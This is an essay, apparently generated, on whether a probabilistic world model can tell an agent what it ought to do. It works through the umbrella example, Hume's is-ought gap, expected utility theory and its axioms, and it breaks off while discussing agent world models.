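# Whether a Probabilistic World Model Can Tell an Agent What It Ought to Do

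## The umbrella example and the gap between "is" and "ought"

A probabilistic world model gives the probability of each outcome, including outcomes that depend on what someone does. A weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is a small part of such a model. With common knowledge about umbrellas added, the model also covers what will happen to a person who goes out with or without one. Most people go straight from there to advice ("you ought to take an umbrella") without finding the step odd. David Hume did find such steps odd, and remarked in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without ever explaining how. Philosophers now use the term "is-ought gap" for the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows from descriptive premises alone. The umbrella is a useful example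 because hardly anyone would dispute the advice, yet it is hard to say where the "ought" comes from.

### Two acts and two kinds of weather

The umbrella is the opening example in Briggs's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Briggs divides the problem into acts (what the walker can do), states (things outside her control that affect how the walk turns out) and outcomes. For a walker named Ann, with rain at 30%, the layout is this:

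| | It rains (30%) | It stays dry (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann carries the umbrella | dry, but encumbered | dry, but encumbered |
| Ann leaves it at home | soaked | dry, with her hands free |

Everything in the table comes from the world model. If Ann trusts the forecast, 0.3 becomes her credence in rain, which is her degree of belief expressed as a probability. Decision theorists often read probabilities this way, though Briggs points out that the mathematics doesn't require this. The 0.3 could instead be an objective chance, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants.

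What Ann needs for her choice is a conditional probability, the probability of an outcome given that she does one thing or the other. A method that Briggs credits to Savage is to fix an act, go through the states, and add up the probabilities of those in which the act leads to the outcome:

$$P_A(o) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, f_{A,s}(o)$$

Here $f_{A,s}(o)$ is 1 if act $A$ in state $s$ leads to outcome $o$, and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the umbrella gives Ann a 0.3 probability of a soaking and a 0.7 probability of a dry walk with free hands. Carrying it makes "dry, but encumbered" certain. A rival definition, Jeffrey's, takes the ratio $P(A \,\&\, o)/P(A)$ instead, and the two can come apart when an act is evidence about a state that the agent doesn't control. They agree here, since Ann already has the forecast and her own decision tells her nothing further about the rain. (A stranger watching the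 street is in a different position: to him, umbrellas are decent evidence of rain.)

Ann likes a dry walk with free hands best and a soaking least, but the table doesn't contain that ranking. Preferring one option to another, as Steele and Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), roughly means considering it more desirable or more worth choosing. Someone who enjoys walking in the rain could accept every number in the table and still leave the umbrella at home.

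The probability of rain and a ranking of the outcomes are not enough to determine whether to take the umbrella. Briggs works through two versions of the case in which rain is equally likely and the walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order. They differ only in how much better she considers one outcome than another, and this changes the advice from taking the umbrella to leaving it. If Ann's neighbour Ben ranks the outcomes as she does but minds getting soaked much less, the same 30% chance of rain can be a good reason for her to carry an umbrella but not for him.

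Ann also needs a rule that connects the probabilities and the strength of her preferences to a choice. Neither the forecast nor her dislike of getting wet contains that rule. The orthodox rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability. Steele and Stefánsson describe this as part of a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate.

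### What Hume asked for

Hume's famous paragraph on "is" and "ought" ends *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise* in which he argues that people don't tell virtue from vice by reason alone. Almost as an afterthought, he says that every system of morality he has read begins in the ordinary way, by establishing that God exists or making observations about human affairs. Then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Since this "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume thinks the writer should point it out, explain it, and give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable", that the new relation could be deduced from others entirely different from it. He adds that attention to this small matter would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

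Read literally, the passage is a request for an explanation. Later philosophers drew from it the stronger thesis that no valid deduction leads from premises containing only "is" to a conclusion containing "ought". Cohon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, describes this as the dominant twentieth-century interpretation and notes that R. M. Hare and others endorse the thesis under the name "Hume's Law". On Cohon's account, other interpreters take Hume to be making a point about how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice. On this reading, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to acquire those ideas, but once they have them, they may well reach particular moral conclusions from facts.

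In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu calls the milder reading "Hume's Challenge". On this reading, inferences from "is" to "ought" face a difficulty, which Hume himself overcomes. The two main reasons for reading him this way are that he hedges, writing "seems", and that he appears to make such inferences himself, as Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1959. As an example, Qu cites Hume's judgment that celibacy, fasting and the other "monkish virtues" are vices because they harm and displease both the people who have them and others.

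Qu finds neither support convincing. Hume issues a very similar challenge about reasoning from past to future, and he clearly thinks nobody can meet that one. Qu also finds an unstated premise in the argument about the monkish virtues, that mental qualities harmful and disagreeable in this way are vices, and this premise is already a moral one. (MacIntyre had considered that reply and dismissed such a premise as a "compressed definition".) Qu goes further than most defenders of the law and takes Hume to exclude probable inferences from "is" to "ought" as well as deductive ones. The point about "subvert" seems to me Qu's best textual argument, since telling an author that a step needs support hardly subverts his system.

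The word "subvert" is probably the best evidence for Qu's view, since telling an author that a step needs support hardly subverts his system. But the paragraph contains no explicit proof that the step is impossible, so Qu has to construct one from the claims in it.

The choice between the two readings matters less for the umbrella example than one might expect from the amount of scholarship on it. On both readings, anyone who infers "Ann ought to carry an umbrella" from the forecast must explain what connects the two. The readings differ over whether anyone could do this without relying on another "ought".

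Hume was writing about morals, and Ann's umbrella raises only a question of prudence, but the logical version of his law still applies. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, traces that version to a common principle of eighteenth-century logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was missing from the premises. If that is the reason for the law, it covers prudential oughts as well as moral ones.

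The principle needs a small repair because of a counterexample from the logician Arthur Prior. A weather version of his argument goes from "it is raining" to "either it is raining or Ann ought to carry an umbrella". The argument is valid and its conclusion contains an "ought", but it would be just as valid with "Ann ought to burn her umbrella" in the same place. Pigden therefore restates the law as a ban on deriving any "ought" that isn't vacuous in this way. Logicians have had to refine the details, because the either-or sentence can also serve as a premise. Combined with "it is not raining", it implies that Ann ought to carry an umbrella. None of this makes it possible to derive advice from a forecast alone.

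An earlier passage in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* is closer to Ann's situation than the famous one. Hume writes that reason can influence conduct in only two ways. People can use it to learn that something exists which is a proper object of one of their passions, or to discover causes and effects and so find the means to what they want. A world model can do both for Ann, since it predicts rain and the effect of using an umbrella. Hume's own example is a man who mistakes an unpleasant fruit for a delicious one and then goes the wrong way about reaching it. Hume thinks these are the only two kinds of error the man can make. Ann, likewise, might misjudge how unpleasant a soaking is, or fail to notice that her umbrella leaks.

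Suppose she makes neither mistake, wants to stay dry, and still leaves the umbrella behind. Cohon observes that Hume never says explicitly whether failing to take the known means to one's end is contrary to reason, and interpreters disagree about what he would have said.

### Three uses of "ought"

Part of the trouble is that "ought" has several uses, three of which Finlay distinguishes in *Oughts and ends* (2008). The predictive "ought" is about what is likely, as in "It ought to stay dry tomorrow." The instrumental "ought" is about the best means to a given end, whether or not the end is worthwhile, as in "If Ann wants to be sure of staying dry, she ought to carry an umbrella." The categorical "ought" is supposed to hold whatever the agent wants, as in "Ann ought to share her umbrella with a child caught in the storm, whether she feels like it or not."

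If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, it ought to stay dry and Ann ought to take her umbrella. These claims don't contradict each other. The first is a prediction, and the forecast alone settles it. Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014), in *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences*, accordingly count such sentences as descriptive, with the example that the streets ought to be wet because it is raining. So a world model can yield an "ought" by itself, but not the kind that tells anybody what to do. The dispute is about the other two uses of "ought", and whether they are as separate from the predictive one as they look.

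### Bridge principles

A bridge principle is a premise that links descriptive claims to claims about what ought to be done. Quintelier and Zijlstra give an example from research on human reasoning: if more intelligent people apply a certain kind of reasoning, we ought to apply it. Combined with the finding that more intelligent people do reason that way, this premise entails that we ought to do so too. They credit Hume with the idea of adding such a premise, which is a generous reading, since he asks for a reason but doesn't say what form it should take.

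Adding a bridge principle can easily make an argument valid. If "everyone ought to carry an umbrella when rain has a 30% chance," then a 30% forecast implies that everyone ought to carry one, including Ben, for whom it isn't worth the trouble. The difficulty is finding a bridge principle that is true and explaining what makes it true.

One possibility is that the bridge is true by definition. Pigden compares it to the step from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife". Logic alone doesn't justify that step, but the meaning of "bachelor" does, and adding the definition as a premise makes the argument logically valid. Pigden thinks Hume denied only that logic by itself could get from "is" to "ought", and left room for definitions. Hume himself defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approval. G. E. Moore later rejected all such definitions, on the ground that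 "good" cannot be defined in terms of anything else. If Pigden is right about Hume, someone who defined "ought" in terms of probability could accept Hume's Law and still derive advice from a forecast, and any dispute would be about whether the definition is correct.

People rarely say how they get from an "is" to an "ought." In *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, Magnus and Mandle (2014) imagine someone who says that we ought to go on a picnic because the weather is gorgeous. We can read the speaker as relying on an unspoken premise, that nice weather is a reason to have a picnic, or as making a reasonable but non-deductive inference that needs no further premise. Magnus and Mandle regard the choice between these readings as practical.

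First Things' *Ought and Is*, a blog post on the popular slogan that you can't get an "ought" from an "is", discusses a reader's suggestion that you can get one from an "is" and a goal. For example, given the rules of chess and the aim of winning, you ought not to sacrifice your queen early. The blogger mostly agrees, but remarks that a statement of someone's goal is also an "is". Similarly, "Ann would much rather carry an umbrella than be soaked" is a fact about Ann, as descriptive as the forecast. Adding it to the premises describes the situation more fully, but if Hume's Law is correct, the premises still don't entail that she ought to do anything.

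### The question and four answers

There are really three questions, then:

1. Does the world model alone yield "Ann ought to carry the umbrella", in a sense that guides action?
2. Does the model yield it once Ann's preferences are among the premises, or does the argument still need a bridge principle?
3. If the advice does follow, is it more than conditional? "Given what she wants, Ann ought to carry the umbrella" may be all that anyone can get, and it leaves open whether she ought to want it.

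There are four competing answers to these questions. Some philosophers and decision theorists hold that the rule of maximizing expected utility supplies the missing step, because an agent who has those credences and preferences but ignores the rule is irrational. Others reply that the preferences and the rule both come from outside the model, so an adviser can use a forecast, but the forecast is not itself advice. Finlay holds that "ought" statements are themselves about probability. On this account, the predictive use of "ought" is basic, and an instrumental "ought" is a prediction made relative to an end. On the view associated with active inference, a theory of perception and action, preferences can be part of the predictive model, because an agent that wants to stay dry has a model that already gives a high probability to its being dry.

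## The argument that expected utility supplies the missing step

Ann's dislike of getting soaked is a fact about the world, just as the 30% chance of rain is. People who think expected utility gets from "is" to "ought" build their argument on facts of both kinds. They say that nothing could matter to which act is best for Ann except the chance of rain, what an umbrella does and how much she minds each outcome. Even a stranger who doesn't care whether she gets wet could work out the answer from those facts.

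The view is hard to attack partly because it supplies only an instrumental "ought" and leaves open whether Ann's wants are good ones. Thoma, in *Decision Theory* (a survey chapter, not the encyclopedia entry of the same name), explains that supporters often treat the theory as an account of instrumental rationality, which means taking appropriate means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, rejects the view and calls it "neo-Humean" because it measures an outcome's value by the agent's own preferences, regardless of whether the outcome is objectively good.

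A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Bentham and Mill thought of it as pleasure and the absence of pain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes, uses the word for the extent to which the agent wants an outcome, whatever her motive. If Ann hates the thought of ruining a borrowed coat, her utilities reflect that sense of duty as well as her dislike of being cold and wet. We can measure a desire this way without endorsing it. The notes give the example of a person in an abusive relationship, whose degrading choices may well serve her strong desire to please her partner. We can still say that she should have other desires.

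### The calculation

Carrying the umbrella costs Ann 2 in any weather, a soaking costs her 10, and a dry walk without the umbrella costs her nothing. With these numbers in the cells, the table from the first section becomes:

| | It rains (30%) | It stays dry (70%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann carries the umbrella | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Ann leaves it at home | −10 | 0 | −3 |

To get the last column, Ann lists the acts open to her and the states of the weather that matter. She takes the probability of each state from the forecast and enters a utility for each combination of act and state. Then she multiplies each utility by the probability at the top of its column and adds along the row. In symbols, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

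$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, u(A,s)$$

where $u(A,s)$ is the utility of what happens if she does $A$ in state $s$. For the two acts this gives

$$EU(\text{carry}) = 0.3 \times (-2) + 0.7 \times (-2) = -2$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.3 \times (-10) + 0.7 \times 0 = -3$$

Since −2 is greater than −3, Ann should carry the umbrella.

If she leaves the umbrella behind, she gets 0 if it stays dry and −10 if it rains, and −3 is the average over many such days. Over a hundred days, each with a 30% chance of rain, she could expect about thirty soakings, for a total of about −300, compared with −200 for carrying the umbrella every time.

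The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let $p$ be the probability of rain, $C$ the cost of carrying and $L$ the loss from a soaking. Carrying gives $-C$ whatever the weather, and leaving gives $-pL$ on average. Carrying is therefore better when

$$-C > -pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The fraction $C/L$ is the cost-loss ratio. Ann's is 2/10, so she should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. At exactly 20% both acts come to −2 and it doesn't matter what she does. At 15%, leaving it costs her only 1.5 on average, and she should leave it. (Ben's loss is 5, which makes his ratio 0.4, so at 30% he should leave his at home.)

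Many everyday decisions have this form. In *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on making decisions with explicit probabilities and values, Karnofsky considers travel insurance that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of paying out $500. The expected payout is $5, so he concludes that he shouldn't buy it. The 1% probability is below the cost-loss ratio of 10/500, or 2%. Karnofsky uses dollars in place of utilities, which does little harm with sums this small but would be a bad way to decide whether to insure a house, because the harm from a large loss can be far out of proportion to the dollars lost. Wedgwood points out that people who maximized expected money would never pay more for a policy than its expected payout, so nobody could run an insurance business.

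The simple ratio assumes that the umbrella works perfectly. If it leaks, so that walking in the rain with it lowers Ann's utility by another 2, the umbrella prevents a loss of only 8 when it rains, and the threshold rises to 2/8, or 25%.

It also assumes that her choice is no evidence about the weather. Suppose that falling air pressure brings rain and also, without Ann's noticing, makes her more inclined to take an umbrella. It might then rain on only 10% of the days when she leaves it behind, although the overall chance is 30%. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of rain given that she leaves the umbrella, so leaving it has an expected utility of −1, which is higher than that of carrying it. Causal decision theorists still use 30%, because leaving an umbrella at home does not prevent rain.

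Thoma presents this dispute through Newcomb's Problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a second box, which contains $1,000. Players who take only the closed box tend to end up richer. Yet the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Philosophers still disagree about what to do. On an ordinary day the two versions of the formula give Ann the same advice, but having two versions is a minor problem for the claim that the facts alone fix the best act, because someone who knew everything about Ann and the weather would still have to decide which version to use.

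### Where the utilities come from

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numbers like −10 meant anything. If someone chooses tea over coffee, an observer can conclude that she ranks tea higher, but apparently not by how much. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this the ordinalist challenge. It is serious because Ann's ranking of the outcomes alone doesn't settle what she should do.

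Frank Ramsey found a way around the problem in 1926, using choices between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. To measure Ann's utility for walking dry with the umbrella, we first assign −10 to a soaking and 0 to a dry walk with free hands. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the choice of 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. We then offer her a choice between a dry walk with the umbrella for certain and a draw from a bag of a hundred balls, where a white ball means a dry walk with free hands and a black ball means a soaking.

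With five black balls in the bag she would rather draw, and with forty she takes the umbrella. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at twenty black balls. The expected utility of the draw is then

$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -2$$

and since she considers the umbrella exactly as good as the draw, its utility is −2 as well. The method assumes that Ann's credence in drawing a black ball matches the proportion of black balls in the bag. Otherwise her answer would reveal a mixture of what she wants and what she believes.

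The advice doesn't depend on the arbitrary starting numbers. If the free-handed walk gets 100 instead of 0, the other two outcomes become 98 and 90. Ann's threshold is the difference between the best and middle outcomes divided by the difference between the best and worst, which is still 2/10. Thoma notes that such ratios are the same in every utility function that represents a person's preferences.

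Steele and Stefánsson point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that measuring utilities this way doesn't show whether one person's units are larger than another's. Ann's 10 and Ben's 5 mean that she will accept a smaller risk of a soaking than he will to avoid carrying an umbrella, but not that she suffers twice as much in the rain.

For any of this to work, Ann's answers have to fit together, and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly how. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with five conditions, called axioms. The options $A$, $B$ and $C$ can be plain outcomes or lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities.

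| Axiom | What it requires | An example for Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them | She can compare a soaking with a missed bus |
| Transitivity | If she prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, she prefers $A$ to $C$, and likewise for indifference | If she prefers an umbrella to a raincoat and a raincoat to a poncho, she prefers an umbrella to a poncho |
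| Continuity | If she prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, some lottery between $A$ and $C$ is better than $B$ but worse than $A$, and another is worse than $B$ but better than $C$ | Some risk of a soaking is small enough to accept for the sake of free hands, and some risk is too large |
| Independence | If she likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, she likes a chance of $A$ (otherwise $C$) at least as much as the same chance of $B$ (otherwise $C$) | If she likes umbrellas at least as much as raincoats, she still does when a coin toss may keep her at home anyway |
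| Reduction | Lotteries that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities are equally good, even if one of them has several stages | A 50% chance of facing a 40% risk of a soaking is as good as a single 20% risk |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected values rank every lottery as she does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If $u$ and $u'$ both represent Ann's preferences, then $u' = au + b$ for some positive $a$ and some $b$.

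Of these conditions on preferences, transitivity has the best-known defence, which Steele and Stefánsson call the money pump. Suppose Ann prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, a poncho to a raincoat, and an umbrella to a poncho. Starting with an umbrella, she swaps it for a raincoat, swaps the raincoat for a poncho, and then pays a dollar to exchange the poncho for an umbrella. She has agreed to every trade and ends up where she started, but a dollar poorer.

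Completeness is harder to defend. Thoma recalls Sartre's young man, who has to choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. He may think for a long time without coming to prefer either, yet it would be odd to call him indifferent. Steele and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists therefore require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other conditions. Some theorists reject independence and defend rival rules for choice under risk.

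The lecture notes use the theorem to argue for maximizing expected utility. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, so by the theorem some utility function represents them. That function is the agent's true utility function, so a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

The theorem is mathematics and contains no "ought". The "ought" enters with the claim that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. According to the notes, the claim that people ought to follow expected utility reduces to the claim that their preferences ought to satisfy these axioms. The argument therefore still has a bridge principle, but a more attractive one than before. Most people will agree that Ann shouldn't pay to go around in a circle, but far fewer would agree, without an argument, that she ought to multiply utilities by probabilities and add them up.

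Karnofsky stresses that the theorems require people only to act as if they maximized expected utility, not to calculate it, much as most people eat a fairly steady number of calories without counting them. He suspects that real people don't do even that, and says this "isn't necessarily a big deal". If he is right, the "ought" that comes from the axioms can't be very strong.

### "Ought" as a claim about means

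Some writers think no extra step is needed because the instrumental "ought" is already a descriptive claim. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does not go that far, but a LessWrong post, *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, argues for this view with an example about dieting. It translates the advice that someone who wants to lose weight ought to eat fewer calories than she burns into the claim that doing so will get her what she wants, or at least make it more likely. That claim is a prediction, so if the translation is right, a world model that covers diets and weight can also produce the advice.

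In Ann's case, the translation would be that carrying an umbrella makes her more likely to satisfy her desire to stay dry. That is true whether the chance of rain is 30% or 1%, but nobody thinks she ought to carry an umbrella at 1%. The translation covers only one desire at a time, and Ann also wants her hands free.

*Is and Ought Revisited* (2018), a post on the Atheist Ethicist blog, addresses a related difficulty. The blogger had long argued that if an agent wants something to be the case and a certain act will bring it about, the agent ought to perform that act. A discussion on Facebook exposed a flaw in this argument. Someone who wants the sun to rise and does a chicken dance will get what he wants, but the sun would have risen anyway. The blogger therefore adds the condition that the desired state would not come about without the act.

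The repaired argument still doesn't fit a probabilistic forecast. It assumes that Ann will get wet without the umbrella, but she has a 70% chance of staying dry. The blogger also limits his conclusion to a weak "ought", which means only that the agent has a reason to act, and other reasons can outweigh it. He accepts that, in this sense, a person who wants money ought to take a friend's, because this means only that the person has a motive.

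Expected utility solves both problems because it allows for the chance that Ann stays dry anyway and weighs her wish to stay dry against her wish for free hands. A better translation of "Given what she wants, Ann ought to carry the umbrella" would be "Of the acts open to Ann, carrying has the highest expected utility by her own credences and utilities." This is a descriptive claim, and the table shows that it is true. But the translation presupposes that expected utility is the right theory of decision. Someone who preferred a different rule would translate the sentence differently, and the facts about Ann and the weather wouldn't settle which translation was correct.

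G. E. Moore would have objected that Ann can accept that −2 is greater than −3 and still sensibly ask whether she ought to take the umbrella. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* answers such objections by saying that once a speaker has said what he means by a word, it is out of place to ask whether he *really* means it. That works for a stipulated definition, but it doesn't show that Ann was asking about expected utility when she asked what she ought to do. The post itself concedes this when it raises the suspicion that a stipulated meaning of "ought" never matches what a person had in mind.

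### Whether utility can be a reason

Ann arrived at −2 by judging that drawing from a bag with twenty black balls was as good as carrying the umbrella. The bag gave her a 20% chance of a soaking and an 80% chance of a dry walk with free hands, which is exactly what she gets by leaving the umbrella at home when rain has a 20% chance. Her judgment therefore already set how likely rain must be before she would rather carry the umbrella. Her cost-loss ratio is that same threshold, so the formula's advice only restates her own answer.

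*Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017) describes how students come to overlook this. They learn to calculate the utility of a $100 bet on a fair coin from the utilities of $100 and of nothing, and they naturally assume the calculation explains why someone would want the bet. But utilities are indices that represent preferences. If that is all they are, the preference for the bet is one of the preferences they represent. High expected utility then can't be Ann's reason for carrying the umbrella, just as a team's place in the league table can't be the reason it won its matches.

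Many decision theorists think of utility this way. Thoma calls them constructivists, because they treat utility functions as theoretical constructs that conveniently represent preferences. She accepts that, on their reading, the instruction to maximize expected utility in a way makes no sense. A person already follows it by doing what she prefers if her preferences satisfy the axioms, and she has no utility function to maximize if they don't.

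Constructivists respond by changing the instruction. They hold that the theory requires people to have preferences that fit together, which rules out some combinations of preferences. Suppose Ann is indifferent between the umbrella and the bag with twenty black balls, but prefers to leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 30%. Then she ranks a 30% risk of a soaking above the umbrella, and a 20% risk no higher than the umbrella. She is in effect choosing the larger risk of the outcome she likes least and gaining nothing in return. Thoma mentions an argument by David Velleman that coherent preferences make a person more intelligible to herself and others, and that this gives her a reason to have them.

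Even so, the original argument is much weaker. It was supposed to derive "she ought to carry the umbrella" from the forecast and Ann's wants. But consistency rules out a combination of preferences, which Ann can avoid either by taking the umbrella or by deciding that she misjudged the bag and would have accepted thirty-five black balls. The constructivist can't tell her that her original answer about the bag was the true one, because on this view she has no underlying strength of desire that her answers could get right or wrong.

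José Luis Bermúdez's book on decision theory discusses a further weakness, which affects a reading that equates utility with preference and preference with what the agent chooses. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of the book, the complaint is that such a theory has too little normative force because it can't restrict choice in novel situations. Suppose Ann encounters hail for the first time. On this reading, whatever she does reveals how she ranks hail, and none of her earlier choices can show that she is making a mistake.

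An agent can even make inconsistent preferences look consistent by redescribing the outcomes. Suppose Ann would trade an umbrella for a raincoat, the raincoat for a poncho, and the poncho for an umbrella. She could insist that an umbrella received in exchange for a poncho is a different outcome from the umbrella she started with, and then her preferences would no longer form a circle. Thoma reports that several philosophers worry that this kind of redescription always works.

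Redescribing the outcomes to fit an agent's choices is sometimes legitimate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Emily, who picks a red mug over a blue one more or less at random and later turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. Her behaviour violates expected utility theory if the only outcomes are "red mug" and "blue mug", but not if she also cares about keeping what she owns, as many people do.

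The theory therefore needs a limit on how finely people may distinguish outcomes. John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it isn't irrational to prefer one to the other. That would stop Ann, but it requires a judgment about which preferences are reasonable, which the view was supposed to avoid. James Dreier instead asks whether the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. This keeps the theory neutral about what people want, but it allows more excuses.

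### Utility as strength of desire

The other main response is to deny that utility is just a record of preferences. Richard Jeffrey, for example, took utilities to be degrees of desire. On this realist reading, Ann's −10 describes how much she wants to avoid a soaking, and would do so even if nobody had ever offered her a bag of balls. The gambles only measure her desire, as a thermometer measures temperature. Ann can then calculate −2 and −3 before she has any preference between carrying the umbrella and leaving it, and the result can be her reason for forming one.

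This restores the argument's original direction, from the forecast and Ann's wants to the act, but it also assumes more about psychology. Thoma observes that the advice is useful only to people who have access to their own credences and strengths of desire. Ann can probably say whether a soaking is much worse than carrying an umbrella, but she would struggle to say that it is five times as bad, even though this is an easy case. Karnofsky considers putting values on outcomes the least practical step in the procedure, and mentions the attempt to value a human life in dollars.

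The lecture notes give some reason to think that an overall strength of desire still exists. Ann may have many motives, but she can't take the umbrella for one and leave it at home for another, so she must somehow weigh them against each other. This is a persuasive argument that a ranking exists, but the notes themselves describe the numerical precision of utility functions as an idealization.

The theorem can't close this gap. It shows that if Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms, they can be *represented* by a utility function, but Thoma points out that she could also be represented in some other way. The premise that the function is her true utility function needs its own support. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further, arguing that theorems of this kind can neither explain what credences and utilities are nor justify the rule of maximizing expected utility.

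Wedgwood explains that all the known proofs of the theorem rely on structural assumptions, including that the agent has a complete ranking of an infinite range of options. He argues that even rational people have no such ranking. This is a more serious problem for constructivists than for realists, because constructivists hold that having a utility function is nothing more than having preferences that satisfy the axioms. A realist can reply that strengths of desire may be measurable without the theorem.

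Without the theorem, realists need another argument for maximizing expected utility. Thoma describes one by Richard Pettigrew, which starts from the idea that utility includes everything Ann cares about. When she doesn't know how a walk will turn out, it seems sensible for her to go by her best estimate of its utility. A result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti supports using the expected value as the best estimate, because if her estimates depart from expected values, some other estimates would be more accurate whatever happens.

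Suppose a soaking has a utility of 0 and a dry walk with free hands has a utility of 1. If rain has a 30% chance, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7. Ann gives rain a credence of 0.3 but estimates the utility of leaving the umbrella at only 0.5. Ben gives rain a credence of 0.4 and estimates the utility at 0.6, which is the expected value for his credence. Each person's score is the sum of the squared errors in their two numbers, so lower is better. If it stays dry, Ann scores 0.34 and Ben 0.32. If it rains, Ann scores 0.74 and Ben 0.72, so she does worse than Ben in both cases. If she had combined her credence of 0.3 with an estimate of 0.7, no other pair of numbers could have beaten hers in both.

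This is a good argument about estimation. It shows that Ann's estimate of the utility of leaving the umbrella behind should be −3 on the original scale. But Pettigrew takes as plausible the further claim that she ought to choose the act with the highest estimate. Thoma says that realists need to argue that rational agents ought to have maximum utility as a goal.

Wedgwood doesn't think preferences can supply the missing step. In his view, rational choices maximize the expectation of a certain kind of objective goodness. He keeps the probabilities and the arithmetic, but takes the values from this goodness instead of the agent's preferences. His main argument is that preferences, as neo-Humeans conceive of them, can't be measured by a utility function. He also raises a simpler question, which doesn't depend on how utility is measured. He asks what authority preferences have over what a person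 should do, and why someone who can resist her preferences shouldn't sometimes do so.

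## The reply that the preferences come from outside the model

Whatever authority preferences have over a person, a weather forecast doesn't contain any. Ann's neighbour Ben reads the same forecast and finds the same 30%. Carrying an umbrella comes to −2 for him, as it does for Ann, but a soaking costs him only 5, which changes the figure for leaving it at home:

$$EU_{\text{Ben}}(\text{leave}) = 0.3 \times (-5) + 0.7 \times 0 = -1.5$$

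Ben should leave his umbrella at home on a day when Ann should take hers. They agree about the weather and about what umbrellas do, so the difference must come from something other than these beliefs.

Forecasts often sound like advice because most people would respond to them in the same way. At a 90% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected value of −9 for Ann and −4.5 for Ben, and both should carry one. At 10%, both should leave it. They should act differently only between 20% and 40%. Despite this agreement, no forecast, however definite, settles what to do for everyone who reads it, and there is a short proof of this.

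### Reversing the signs

Take any set of probabilities, and suppose that act $A$ has a higher expected utility than act $B$ for some agent. Now imagine a second agent who accepts exactly the same probabilities but whose utilities are the first agent's with the signs reversed, so that $u^*(A,s) = -u(A,s)$. For every act,

$$EU^*(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,\bigl(-u(A,s)\bigr) = -EU(A)$$

So if $EU(A) > EU(B)$, then $EU^*(A) < EU^*(B)$. Every strict ranking of acts reverses, although no probability has changed. If the probabilities entailed that $A$ was the act to choose, both agents should choose $A$, but the second agent should not.

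Ann's opposite number gets 10 from a soaking, 2 from carrying an umbrella and 0 from a dry walk without one. At 30% she should leave the umbrella at home, by 3 to 2, and if rain were certain she should leave it by 10 to 2. (This isn't a harmless change of units, since rescaling a utility function means multiplying it by a positive number.)

Hardly anyone has the reversed preferences, but the proof still works, because an entailment has to hold in every possible case. Anyone who dismisses those preferences as unreasonable has added a premise about what it is reasonable to want, and the forecast doesn't contain that premise either.

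Even the forecast and Ben's utilities together don't determine what he should do. Suppose he chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −2 if he carries the umbrella and −5 if he leaves it, so under this rule he should carry it. The rule may be a bad one, since he would have to carry the umbrella even if the chance of rain were one in a million. But showing that the rule is bad requires an argument about how to decide, which no fact about the weather can provide.

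Some research on artificial agents defines the environment separately from the agent's goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe an environment by its states, the actions available, and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They leave out the reward function, which in most work of this kind specifies how good each result is. The agent receives its goal as a separate input, and its policy is a rule for choosing an action given the goal and the history so far.

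Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Richens and colleagues go in another direction and recover the world model from the policy. They offer the agent goals of the form "achieve this or achieve that", where it can't pursue both. A competent agent goes for the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal how likely it takes each to be. For an agent that can handle goals with up to $n$ successive steps, and that falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction $\delta$, they prove that the error in each recovered probability is no larger than

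$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

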